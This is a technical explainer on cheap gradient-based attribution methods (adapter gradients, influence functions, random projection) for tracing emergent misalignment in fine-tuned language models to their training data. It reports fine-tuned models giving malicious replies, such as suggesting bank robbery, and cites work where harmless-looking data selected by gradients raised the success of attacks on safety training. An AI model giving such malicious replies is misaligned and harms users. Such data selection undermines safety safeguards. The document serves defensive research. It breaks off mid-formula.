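# Cheap gradient features for tracing a fine-tuned model's behaviour to its training data

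## Why tracing misalignment to training examples is expensive

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) on a narrow dataset. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. For a misaligned model, it would give a developer a ranked list of examples to inspect, or to delete before retraining. The usual methods compare gradients, but a large model's gradients take up so much space that comparing them directly quickly becomes impractical.

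### Bad car advice

The datasets in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) illustrate the problem. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. In one question, the dashboard lights flicker after the car has stood overnight. The correct answer recommends seeing a mechanic about a possible electrical fault. The subtly wrong answer attributes the flickering to condensation on the gauges and recommends waiting for the next routine service. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first.

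A person who read the answer about condensation would call it a mistake, and probably a minor one. Yet the subtly wrong datasets produced slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. (Part of that gap may come from the grading, since models trained on cartoonishly wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which Wang and colleagues did not count as misaligned.)

Wrong answers can misalign a model even when they aren't dangerous. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to maths problems. The share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. They also took 12 real facts and taught the model a false version of each in two ways: one dataset asserted the falsehood, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true.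 The coherent-world dataset misaligned the model less for 11 of the 12 facts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, although it and a GPT-4o judge flagged between 76% and 99% of overtly harmful medical and financial advice. So two datasets can teach the same false claim and pass the same filter, yet misalign the model to different degrees.

Even correct, ordinary data can make a model less safe. In a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, described by Reddy, Abbas and colleagues in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples, picked by their gradients, raised the success rate of attacks on a model's safety training to over 70%, against 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the 100 were lists and maths questions. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used 1,000 rows of chat data that had all passed content moderation. Removing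 the rows that a forecasting method picked out left most of the models tested less misaligned than removing half the rows at random. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes unsafe replies from models whose training data was acceptable in its original context.

It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on natural, human-written data and saw broad misalignment only where the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Still, a developer who has a misaligned model and a dataset that looks fine cannot tell from the text alone what each example does to the model, and needs some way to measure it.

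### The gradient of an example

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, a list of $p$ numbers, and $z_i$ for the $i$-th training example. The loss $\ell(z_i,\theta)$ is a number that is large when the model gives the example's answer a low probability. The per-example gradient is

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z_i,\theta),$$

a list of $p$ slopes, one for each parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training on the example moves the parameters the other way, from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small step size.

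Now take the behaviour that needs explaining, for instance the model's loss on the answer "rob a bank", and call it $\phi$. Its gradient $q = \nabla_\theta \phi$ is the query gradient. One small training step on $z_i$ changes $\phi$ by roughly

$$-\eta\,(q \cdot g_i),$$

where the dot product $q \cdot g_i$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the dot product is positive, training on $z_i$ lowers the loss on the bank answer, which makes that answer more likely. If it is near zero, the example pushes the model in an unrelated direction. This is why advice about condensation could turn out to be close to advice about robbery: the two texts share no subject, but they may call for similar changes to the parameters.

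The dot product grows with the length of the gradients, so an unusual example with a very large gradient can come out on top for almost any query. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, ran into this with uncorrected scores. The cosine score removes the effect by dividing by both lengths:

$$\cos(q, g_i) = \frac{q \cdot g_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the gradients' direction, so an example that has a stronger effect on the model than the others doesn't score higher for it.

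Misaligned answers share many properties with harmless ones, so a query gradient computed only from bad replies would also favour training examples that teach the model to write in English or to give advice. To avoid this, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, sampled ten replies to each of 44 questions and had a judge model score every reply from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They weighted each reply's gradient by its score minus the average score for that question. Good and bad replies then have weights of opposite sign, so most of what they have in common cancels when the gradients are summed.

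Comparing gradients can help distinguish insecure training examples from secure ones, though sometimes only weakly. Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 insecure-code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were to those of a misaligned model's harmful, non-coding replies. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a fine-tuned Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

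### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

The dot product describes one training step in isolation. It leaves out the other examples, which pull on the same parameters and may undo the change. The influence function is a correction for this, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it from robust statistics into modern machine learning. Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. Give one example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and let training find the new minimum. The rate at which the minimum moves is

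$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = -\,q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i .$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It has a row and a column for every parameter, and each entry gives how quickly the slope of the loss along one parameter changes as another moves. $H^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\top$ turns $q$ into a row so that the product is a single number. Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$. When $\phi$ is a loss, a negative score means that extra weight on the example makes the behaviour more likely. Some papers drop the minus sign and score the effect of deletion instead.

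A model with two parameters shows the effect of the inverse Hessian. Let the curvature be 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, and let the query be $q = (1, 1)$. Examples with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have a dot product of 1 with the query. With the inverse Hessian in between, the products are 0.1 and 10, respectively. The rest of the data constrains the first parameter much more tightly, so a gradient of the same size moves it much less than it would move the second.

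The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neither assumption holds for a language model. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They argued that the estimates remain useful when the assumptions fail, but this has to be checked case by case.

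The Hessian is also too large to store or invert. For a model with $p = 8 \times 10^9$ parameters, it has $p^2 = 6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Every practical method therefore approximates it. K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's block of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by re-estimating the curvature along each of its eigenvectors. The projected Fisher matrix is the average outer product of each gradient with itself, computed after projecting the gradients to fewer dimensions. The crudest approximation is the identity matrix, which reduces the calculation to a plain dot product between gradients.

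### Adapters and full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, every parameter of the model can change. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a frozen matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, the adapted layer uses

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. It limits how many independent directions the adapter can change in that layer. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 32 adjusts 262,144, and one of rank 1 adjusts 8,192.

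Low-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models from identical data. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure-code dataset and got 3.4% misaligned answers with low-rank LoRA, against 0.3% with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave rates above 20%, so the effect does not require an adapter, and Wang and colleagues had used full fine-tuning for GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt's results cover one model family, and some come from a single run. They still justify attributing a model's behaviour using the procedure that produced the model, since an adapter trained on the same data may have learned something else.

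### Ninety-six terabytes

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. In half precision, which uses two bytes per number, the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, as Choe and colleagues note. One such gradient for each of the 6,000 examples in a bad-advice dataset comes to

$$6{,}000 \times 16\ \text{GB} = 96\ \text{TB},$$

for a dataset whose text fits in a few megabytes. A well-funded laboratory could store that. At the cloud price that Choe and colleagues quote, about $0.03 per terabyte per hour, it would cost some $2,100 a month, and reading it back once at 5 GB per second would take more than five hours. But 6,000 examples is a small dataset. Reddy and colleagues worked with Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection of 939,343 examples, and full gradients for all of it would fill about 15 petabytes at the same model size.

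The alternative is to compute the training gradients afresh for each batch of queries and store none of them. The program holds the query gradients in memory, already multiplied by the approximate inverse Hessian. It then runs through the training set, computes each example's gradient, takes its dot product with each query gradient and discards it. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) support this mode in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, and note that it needs no lossy compression of the gradients. But each pass takes about as much compute as one epoch of training, a full run through the data, and every new batch of queries needs another pass. Memory also limits the size of a batch, since each query gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters.

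Choe and colleagues measured the speed of EK-FAC on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where it scored 12.2 pairs of query and training sequence per second. At that rate, scoring 256 queries against a billion tokens of text would take 11,300 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or roughly $45,000 at the hourly price they give. Scoring 256 queries against 6,000 examples would take about 35 hours, or less if the answers are short. Recomputation is therefore practical for one small dataset and a few questions. It becomes a burden when the dataset is large or when an investigator keeps asking new questions, which debugging a misaligned model tends to involve.

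### Two ways to check a ranking

Any shortcut changes the scores, so the new scores need to be checked. Because nobody knows an example's true influence in advance, both standard tests retrain the model on altered data.

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, checks the scores of the whole dataset at once. The tester draws many random subsets $D_1, \dots, D_m$, often half the data each, trains a model on every one and measures the behaviour $f(D_j)$. The prediction for a subset is simply the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the two lists:

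$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[f(D_1),\dots,f(D_m)\big],\ \big[\textstyle\sum_{i\in D_1}\tau_i,\dots,\sum_{i\in D_m}\tau_i\big]\Big).$$

A score of 1 means that the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means that its predictions were unrelated to the outcome. Summing assumes that the effects of examples add up, so a method can lose points when they don't. Scores tend to be low. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, reached at most about 0.21 on ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset, and attributed this partly to weak estimators and partly to randomness in retraining that no method could predict. But randomness is not always the main cause. Over 400 retrained copies of the small model GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues measured 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.98 for MAGIC, a method that differentiates through the entire training run and takes much more compute. Because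 the test needs hundreds of retrainings, it is mostly run on small models. A random half of the data also seldom isolates the handful of examples that an investigator cares about.

In the removal test, the tester deletes the examples that a method ranks highest, retrains, and compares the result with a model that lost the same number of random examples. Deleting the lowest-ranked examples should move the behaviour the other way. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each condition, using four initialisations and three data orders, because a single run could be misleading. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test and observed that examples within one bad dataset differ in how much misalignment they cause.

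A successful removal test is causal evidence that a group of examples affects the behaviour of interest. It does not show that any single example in the group matters, or that the examples in the middle of the ranking are in the right order. It can also understate the effect of an example that has near-duplicates, because the model can still learn the same thing from the remaining copies. Low-ranked examples can still be harmful. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, models trained only on low-ranked bad advice still became misaligned.

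Three shortcuts make the gradients practical to use. The first is to keep only the gradients of a LoRA adapter and ignore those of the frozen weights. The second is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a shorter vector, called the gradient feature. Inner products between these features are roughly the same as those between the original gradients. The third is to store the features on disk, so that later queries can reuse them without running the training examples through the model again. Paulo and colleagues combined adapter gradients with random projection to score their 5,900 training examples.

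## Using only the gradients of the adapter

LoRA fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains only two small matrices, $A$ and $B$. Any misbehaviour it introduces must therefore come from those matrices, which is the argument for keeping only their gradients.

### Two small gradients from one large one

Take one layer and write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to its combined matrix $W + BA$. $G$ has as many entries as $W$, and full fine-tuning would use it to update the layer. Now change the adapter by small amounts $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$. The combined matrix changes by $B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A$, plus a product of the two changes that is too small to matter. The loss changes by the dot product of this matrix with $G$:

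$$\Delta \ell = \langle G,\, B\,\Delta A\rangle + \langle G,\, \Delta B\,A\rangle = \langle B^\top G,\, \Delta A\rangle + \langle G A^\top,\, \Delta B\rangle .$$

The gradient for each factor is the matrix that multiplies its change, so

$$\nabla_A \ell = B^\top G, \qquad \nabla_B \ell = G A^\top .$$

(LoRA programs usually multiply $BA$ by a fixed constant, which then multiplies both gradients as well.)

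Both results are projections of $G$ onto directions that the adapter uses. $B^\top G$ replaces each column of $G$ by its $r$ dot products with the columns of $B$, and $G A^\top$ replaces each row of $G$ by its $r$ dot products with the rows of $A$. Any part of $G$ perpendicular to both sets of directions affects neither gradient.

Rank one makes this easy to picture. $B$ is then a single column $u$ and $A$ a single row $v^\top$. For one token, $G = \delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The two adapter gradients are

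$$\nabla_A \ell = (u\cdot\delta)\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_B \ell = (v\cdot x)\,\delta .$$

The gradient with respect to $v$ is the input $x$, scaled by how far the desired change in output $\delta$ lies along $u$. The gradient with respect to $u$ is $\delta$, scaled by how far $x$ lies along $v$. A token with $u\cdot\delta = 0$ and $v\cdot x = 0$ contributes nothing to either, however large its gradient with respect to the full weight matrix is.

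Training normally starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random. Then $\nabla_A \ell = B^\top G = 0$, so half of the adapter gradient is zero, and the other half, $GA^\top$, is a random projection of the rows of $G$. The first training step sets $B$ to a multiple of $\bar{G}A^\top$, where $\bar{G}$ is the average gradient of the first batch. From then on, the columns of $B$ are combinations of directions from the training gradients, and $\nabla_A \ell$ carries information too. An adapter gradient taken at the start is therefore a generic compression of the full gradient, while a later one depends on what the adapter has learned.

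The adapter gradients have one entry for each number in $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, they are 64 times smaller than $G$ at rank 32 and 2,048 times smaller at rank 1. If every matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model had this shape and its own adapter, the 96 TB of gradients for 6,000 examples would shrink to 1.5 TB at rank 32 and about 47 GB at rank 1. Ordinary backpropagation never has to build $G$, because it works with the short vectors $Ax$ and $B^\top\delta$. Choe and colleagues compress the gradients of ordinary layers with add-on layers of much the same shape. But the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 would still take about 235 TB at rank 32, so large datasets need further compression.

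### DataInf and LESS

Two methods from 2023 and 2024 established the practice, and they spent the saving differently. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, used it to afford an inverse Hessian. They worked layer by layer and replaced the Hessian with the average outer product of the per-example gradients, plus a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix. This addition, called damping, makes the matrix invertible. Inverting it is still expensive, so they swapped the order of two operations and averaged the inverses instead of inverting the average:

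$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_j g_j g_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac1N\sum_j \big(g_j g_j^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}, \qquad \big(g g^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac1\lambda\Big(I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g\rVert^2}\Big).$$

The formula on the right is exact, and it reduces the whole influence score to dot products between gradients, so nobody has to store or invert a matrix. The swap on the left is an approximation. For example, the average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose inverse is 0.5, but the average of their inverses is 0.67. Kwon and colleagues proved that the error in a layer's inverse grows at most with the square of the number of parameters in the layer. They admit that this bound is loose, but it is why they recommend the method for adapters.

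The DataInf experiments, though limited, agree with the bound. They used RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to compute the damped influence function without the swap, fine-tuned with adapters of rank 1, 2 and 4. On one dataset at rank 1, DataInf's scores correlated at 0.64 with the scores computed without the swap, against 0.50 for a plain dot product. DataInf's correlation generally fell as the rank rose. On another dataset, DataInf computed 4,500 scores in 13 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the full calculation.

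They also tested DataInf on Llama-2-13B-chat, with a training set of maths word problems in ten classes. DataInf ranked training problems of the same class as the test problem above the others almost perfectly, whereas the plain dot product did so 77% of the time. But sharing a class is only a stand-in for influence, and DataInf has done much worse on a different stand-in. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) hid 66 toxic examples in each of two pools of about 10,000 chat examples and measured how well each method ranked them at the top. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random ordering gives less than 0.01, DataInf scored 0.15 and 0.18, while GradSim, a simple comparison of gradients, scored 0.63 and 0.69. On a second task, finding the training sentences that express a given fact, the two methods did about equally well. So an approximate inverse Hessian can make a ranking worse,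 even when the adapter is small.

LESS left the Hessian out. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, wanted to pick, from 270,000 instruction-following examples, the 5% that would most help a model with a particular kind of task, given a few examples of the task. This is attribution in reverse, since it looks for data that will produce a behaviour rather than data that did, but the score is the same sort of quantity. They first trained an adapter briefly on a random 5% of the data for four epochs and saved the model after each. Then they scored every candidate $z_i$ by

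$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} \bar\eta_t \,\cos\big(\nabla \phi(\theta_t),\; \Gamma(z_i, \theta_t)\big),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the adapter after epoch $t$, $\bar\eta_t$ is the average learning rate in that epoch, and $\phi$ is the loss on the task examples. $\Gamma$ is the update that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would make for the example. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square and divides one by the root of the other, so the step it takes can point in a rather different direction from the raw gradient. The choice of cosine over dot product also came from a practical problem. The loss of an answer is an average over its tokens, and short answers turn out to have longer gradients, so a dot product kept selecting short examples and the resulting models were markedly worse.

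The adapter gradient was less than 2% of the size of LLaMA-2-7B, the model that Xia and colleagues used for most of their tests. Storing it for every example and epoch would still have taken too much space, so they used a random projection to reduce each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Across three models and three benchmarks, training on the selected 5% of the data beat training on a random 5% in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the full dataset in five.

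Without the brief training run, using gradients from the original model, the selected data gave an average score of 46.2 across the three benchmarks, against 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for the standard method. Part of the gap may arise because Adam's averages don't exist before training starts, so Xia and colleagues had to use raw gradients there. Saving only one checkpoint from the training run instead of four gave 47.8. Both results fit the algebra above, in which the directions that $A$ and $B$ project onto come from training and keep changing during it.

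### How current tools use adapter gradients

The LESS score is still in use. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) takes it as a ready-made measure of similarity between candidate and task examples, on which to run several selection algorithms. Kachler and colleagues simplify it further, to a single checkpoint and the raw gradient on both sides:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_{A,B}\,\ell(z_i),\; \nabla_{A,B}\,\phi\big).$$

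They compute the gradient on the response alone, leaving out the user's prompt, and they omit the inverse Hessian on the grounds that estimates of it can be unstable. They then treat the resulting ranking as ground truth and train a small, faster model to reproduce it.

Bergson, the attribution library by Quirke and colleagues, collects gradients only for the adapter's parameters by default when a user loads a model with an adapter. Quirke and colleagues advise anyone who controls the training run to train a LoRA adapter and to choose its rank according to the compute available for attribution. They discuss the choice of rank only in terms of compute, but a low-rank adapter may not learn the same thing as a higher-rank one. If it doesn't, the attributions explain different learned behaviour.

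In their own case study, they took a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove hazardous biology and fine-tuned rank-32 adapters in all its layers on text that included some of that knowledge. They then used MAGIC, a compute-heavy attribution method, to rank the training tokens by how much they had improved the model's score on a biosecurity test. Removing the top-ranked 10% of tokens and retraining raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Because the ranking came from MAGIC, the result isn't evidence that a cosine similarity that takes little compute would work. It does show that an adapter can hold a whole acquired capability and that attribution can trace it.

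### Whether the adapter contains the change

All of this assumes that the adapter contains the change to be explained, which is true by construction if fine-tuning trained this same adapter. One small training step moves only $A$ and $B$, so the first-order effect of an example on the behaviour is $-\eta$ times the dot product of the adapter gradients. The full gradient would be the wrong thing to compare, because two examples can agree strongly in the part of $G$ that is perpendicular to the adapter's directions. A full dot product would count that agreement, although it does not affect the adapter's update.

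The assumption can still fail in some cases because the directions of $A$ and $B$ change during training. An example that mattered early on, when they pointed elsewhere, can have a small gradient in the final adapter. This is the practical reason for scoring several checkpoints, as LESS does, although it takes several times the compute. Many adapters cover only some layers, but this is not a problem if the same adapter produced the behaviour.

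This approach is harder to apply to a fully fine-tuned model, which has no adapter. To save compute in the same way, an investigator has to train an adapter on the same data and trace the adapted model's behaviour instead. But Drake and Eberstadt found that full fine-tuning and adapter training can produce different models from the same data, so a ranking of training examples for the adapted model may not hold for the fully fine-tuned one.

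There is little direct evidence on whether the two rankings agree. Xia and colleagues found that examples selected with LLaMA-2-7B also improved LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, a model from another family, by nearly as much as examples selected with those models themselves. This is encouraging because it means a ranking can carry over to another model. But they trained all of the final models with LoRA, so the result doesn't show what would happen with full fine-tuning. Kachler and colleagues left a method called IProX out of their comparison because its scores, which imitate full-gradient influence, tracked adapter influence too poorly, though they give no figure. IProX also works through a small proxy model, so the mismatch could come from the proxy rather than from a difference between full and adapter gradients.

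An investigator who ranks training examples using a stand-in adapter should therefore run the removal test on the original model, retraining it with its original procedure but without the top-ranked examples. If misalignment falls there too, the stand-in was good enough.

### The same adapter in different coordinates

There is a more basic objection, which applies even when the adapter is the right one. A model's output depends on $A$ and $B$ only through their product. Multiply $B$ by a positive number $c$, divide $A$ by it, and the product $BA$ is unchanged, so the model gives exactly the same answer to every prompt. The gradients do change. Substituting into the formulas above gives

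$$\nabla_{A'}\ell = c\,B^\top G, \qquad \nabla_{B'}\ell = \frac1c\, G A^\top .$$

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, argues from this kind of rescaling that the size of a gradient is not a property of what a model has learned. For attribution, the quantity of interest is a dot product between two gradients. Let $G_q$ be the full gradient of the query and $G_i$ that of a training example, and split their adapter score into the part from each factor:

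$$a = \langle B^\top G_q,\, B^\top G_i\rangle, \qquad b = \langle G_q A^\top,\, G_i A^\top\rangle .$$

Before the rescaling, the score is $a + b$. Afterwards it is $c^2 a + b/c^2$.

Suppose one training example has $(a, b) = (1, 0.2)$ and another has $(0.2, 0.9)$. In the original coordinates, $c^2 = 1$, they score 1.2 and 1.1, so the first ranks higher. With $c^2 = 0.5$ they score

$$0.5 \times 1 + \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times 0.2 + \frac{0.9}{0.5} = 1.9,$$

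and the second ranks higher by a wide margin. The model is the same and so are the data. The two examples change places at $c^2 \approx 0.935$, which means that shrinking $B$ by a little over 3% is enough.

Rescaling a single layer can swap the order of two examples only when one has the larger $a$ and the other has the larger $b$, because an example with the larger value of both stays ahead for any $c$. However, a real adapter has many layers, each with its own free scale, and each layer also allows more general changes than rescaling. For any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $R$, the pair $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ gives the same product as $B$ and $A$.

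Kim measured how much this matters for other decisions based on gradients. In 66 tests on the attention layers of text classifiers, rescaling pairs of weight matrices left the predictions unchanged, but in the median test it replaced two of the three attention heads with the largest gradients. It also changed whether an example's gradient exceeded a fixed length for a median of 20.8% of examples. Six trained LoRA adapters, three of rank 16 and three of rank 8, had the same problem. Kim chose the scales in these tests. In public models that nobody had deliberately rescaled, the scale needed to give paired attention matrices equal size lay between 0.837 and 1.077, a range that includes the 3% change in the example above. None of the tests ranked training data, so it is unknown how often real attribution rankings would change.

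### Why training coordinates are the right ones

The natural reply is that training itself ran in one set of coordinates, and that the score should be computed in those. This is stronger than it may sound. Kim also works out what one plain gradient step does to the product $BA$ when the factors carry a scale $c$. Leaving out a term in $\eta^2$, a step on example $z_i$ changes the product by

$$-\eta\Big(c^2\, BB^\top G_i + \frac{1}{c^2}\, G_i A^\top A\Big).$$

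The dot product of this change with $G_q$ is the effect on the query, $-\eta(c^2 a + b/c^2)$. So the score that looked arbitrary is exactly the first-order effect of training in those coordinates. Two runs that start from the same function with differently scaled factors will learn different things from the same example. If the run had used $c^2 = 0.5$, the second example in the calculation above would have had a larger effect on the model than the first. A score meant to measure what this training run did should therefore depend on the run's coordinates.

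This reply holds, however, only if the investigator has the adapter as training left it. A tool that compresses or merges adapters may split the product into new factors, and gradients computed on the new factors do not match the actual training run. The reply also depends on the optimiser. Adam divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, which cancels one of the two factors of $c$. The effect of an Adam step therefore varies with $c$ and $1/c$, whereas a plain dot product varies with their squares. LESS avoids this mismatch by using the Adam update for the training example.

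The reply also does not cover an adapter used in place of a fully fine-tuned model. The model under investigation was not trained in the adapter's coordinates, so there is no reason to prefer one scale to another.

### Curvature, cosine and damping

An exact inverse Hessian would make the problem disappear. Put all of the adapter's parameters in one list. The rescaling multiplies the gradient by a diagonal matrix $T$, with $c$ in the places that belong to $A$ and $1/c$ in those that belong to $B$. The Hessian, being made of second derivatives, picks up $T$ on both sides and becomes $THT$. The influence score is then

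$$(Tq)^\top (THT)^{-1} (T g_i) = q^\top H^{-1} g_i,$$

the same as before. The same cancellation works for any mixing matrix $R$.

The trouble is that the exact inverse does not exist. Since changing $c$ has no effect on the loss, the loss is flat along that direction, and every example's gradient has a zero component there. At rank 32, each matrix has $32^2 = 1{,}024$ such flat directions. Estimating the Hessian from gradients makes things worse, because 6,000 examples can supply curvature in at most 6,000 directions, and a single matrix at rank 32 has 262,144 parameters. Practical methods add damping, and damping brings the coordinates back:

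$$(Tq)^\top (THT + \lambda I)^{-1} (T g_i) = q^\top (H + \lambda T^{-2})^{-1} g_i .$$

In the original coordinates, the same $\lambda$ now acts as $\lambda/c^2$ on the entries of $A$ and $\lambda c^2$ on those of $B$. If the curvature is much larger than $\lambda$, this has little effect on the score. If $\lambda$ is larger, the score approaches a plain dot product and depends on $c$ as much as the dot product does.

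Cosine similarity doesn't help either, because it only cancels a factor that multiplies the whole gradient. The rescaling stretches one half of the gradient and shrinks the other, which changes its direction.

The table gives the scores for the two earlier examples, with the first example's score listed first in each cell. We assume that the query gradient has length 1 in each factor, that the training gradients point the same way as the query gradient within each factor, and that the curvature is 1 along these directions.

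| Score | $c^2 = 0.5$ | $c^2 = 1$ | $c^2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.90, 1.90 | 1.20, 1.10 | 2.10, 0.85 |
| Cosine | 0.75, 0.94 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.93, 0.77 |
| Inverse Hessian, no damping | 1.20, 1.10 | 1.20, 1.10 | 1.20, 1.10 |
| Inverse Hessian, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.18, 1.09 | 1.19, 1.09 | 1.19, 1.08 |
| Inverse Hessian, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.47, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.73, 0.43 |

At $c^2 = 0.5$ the order flips once $\lambda$ passes 0.1, a tenth of the curvature. Real methods use damping of about that size. For example, DataInf sets $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry in the layer, which is a tenth of the average curvature under its own approximation. A simple rescaling cancels if the program treats $A$ and $B$ as separate layers, each with its own $\lambda$, but not if one $\lambda$ covers both. With separate layers, each $\lambda$ scales with the squared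 gradients of its factor. Adding separate cosines for the two factors would also cancel a simple rescaling, but neither method cancels a general mixing matrix $R$.

Kim derives a measure of gradient size that survives any $R$. It amounts to the part of $G$ that the adapter can act on, with the lengths of the columns of $B$ and the rows of $A$ divided out, and it takes only the two adapter gradients and the inverses of two $r$ by $r$ matrices to compute. The same construction extends to a dot product between two examples:

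$$\langle \Pi_B G_q + G_q \Pi_A - \Pi_B G_q \Pi_A,\;\; G_i \rangle,$$

where $\Pi_B$ projects onto the space that the columns of $B$ span and $\Pi_A$ onto the space that the rows of $A$ span. For an adapter that training itself produced, this discards something real, namely the scales at which the run took its steps. It makes more sense for a stand-in adapter, whose scales mean nothing. Kim cautions that a score can be independent of coordinates and still select the wrong things, and only a retraining test could show whether this one ranks training examples any better.

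## Random projection and the TRAK method

If even adapter gradients take up too much space, random projection can shorten them, or the gradients of a whole model, to a length $k$ that fits on disk. The scores get noisier as $k$ shrinks, and the noise matters most for training examples that are only weakly linked to the behaviour.

### Why a random matrix roughly preserves inner products

Take a matrix $P$ with $k$ rows and $p$ columns, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance $1/k$. Multiplying a gradient by $P$ gives $k$ numbers, each of them the dot product of the gradient with one random row. Write $r$ for such a row. It turns the query gradient $q$ into the number $r\cdot q$ and the training gradient $g$ into $r\cdot g$, and the product of the two is

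$$(r\cdot q)(r\cdot g) = \sum_a r_a^2\, q_a g_a \;+\; \sum_{a\neq b} r_a r_b\, q_a g_b .$$

In the first sum, $r_a^2$ averages $1/k$, so the sum averages $(q\cdot g)/k$. In the second, $r_a$ and $r_b$ are independent and have mean zero, so every term averages zero. Each row therefore gives a very noisy estimate of $(q\cdot g)/k$, and the dot product of the two short vectors adds up all $k$ estimates, which gives $q\cdot g$ on average. Both gradients have to go through the same matrix, because with separate matrices the first sum would also average zero and the result would contain no information about $q\cdot g$.

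Tadić, Becker and Neville (2024), in *Node Similarities under Random Projections*, worked out the size of the noise for normally distributed entries. They wanted to compare nodes in large graphs, but their formulas hold for any two vectors. For large $k$, the projected dot product is approximately normal, with mean $q\cdot g$ and variance

$$\frac1k\Big(\lVert q\rVert^2\lVert g\rVert^2 + (q\cdot g)^2\Big).$$

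So the error scales with the product of the lengths of $q$ and $g$ and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, which means that halving it takes four times as many values. The error doesn't depend on the original dimension $p$, because a matrix of normal random numbers has the same statistics after any rotation. We can rotate the coordinates so that $q$ and $g$ both lie in the plane of the first two axes. Then only the first two columns of $P$ matter, since the others multiply zeros. A gradient with 8 billion entries therefore loses no more accuracy than one with a million for the same $k$.

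There is also a guarantee for many vectors at once, a form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. For $n$ vectors, if

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{4(1+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{n(n-1)}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every pair satisfies

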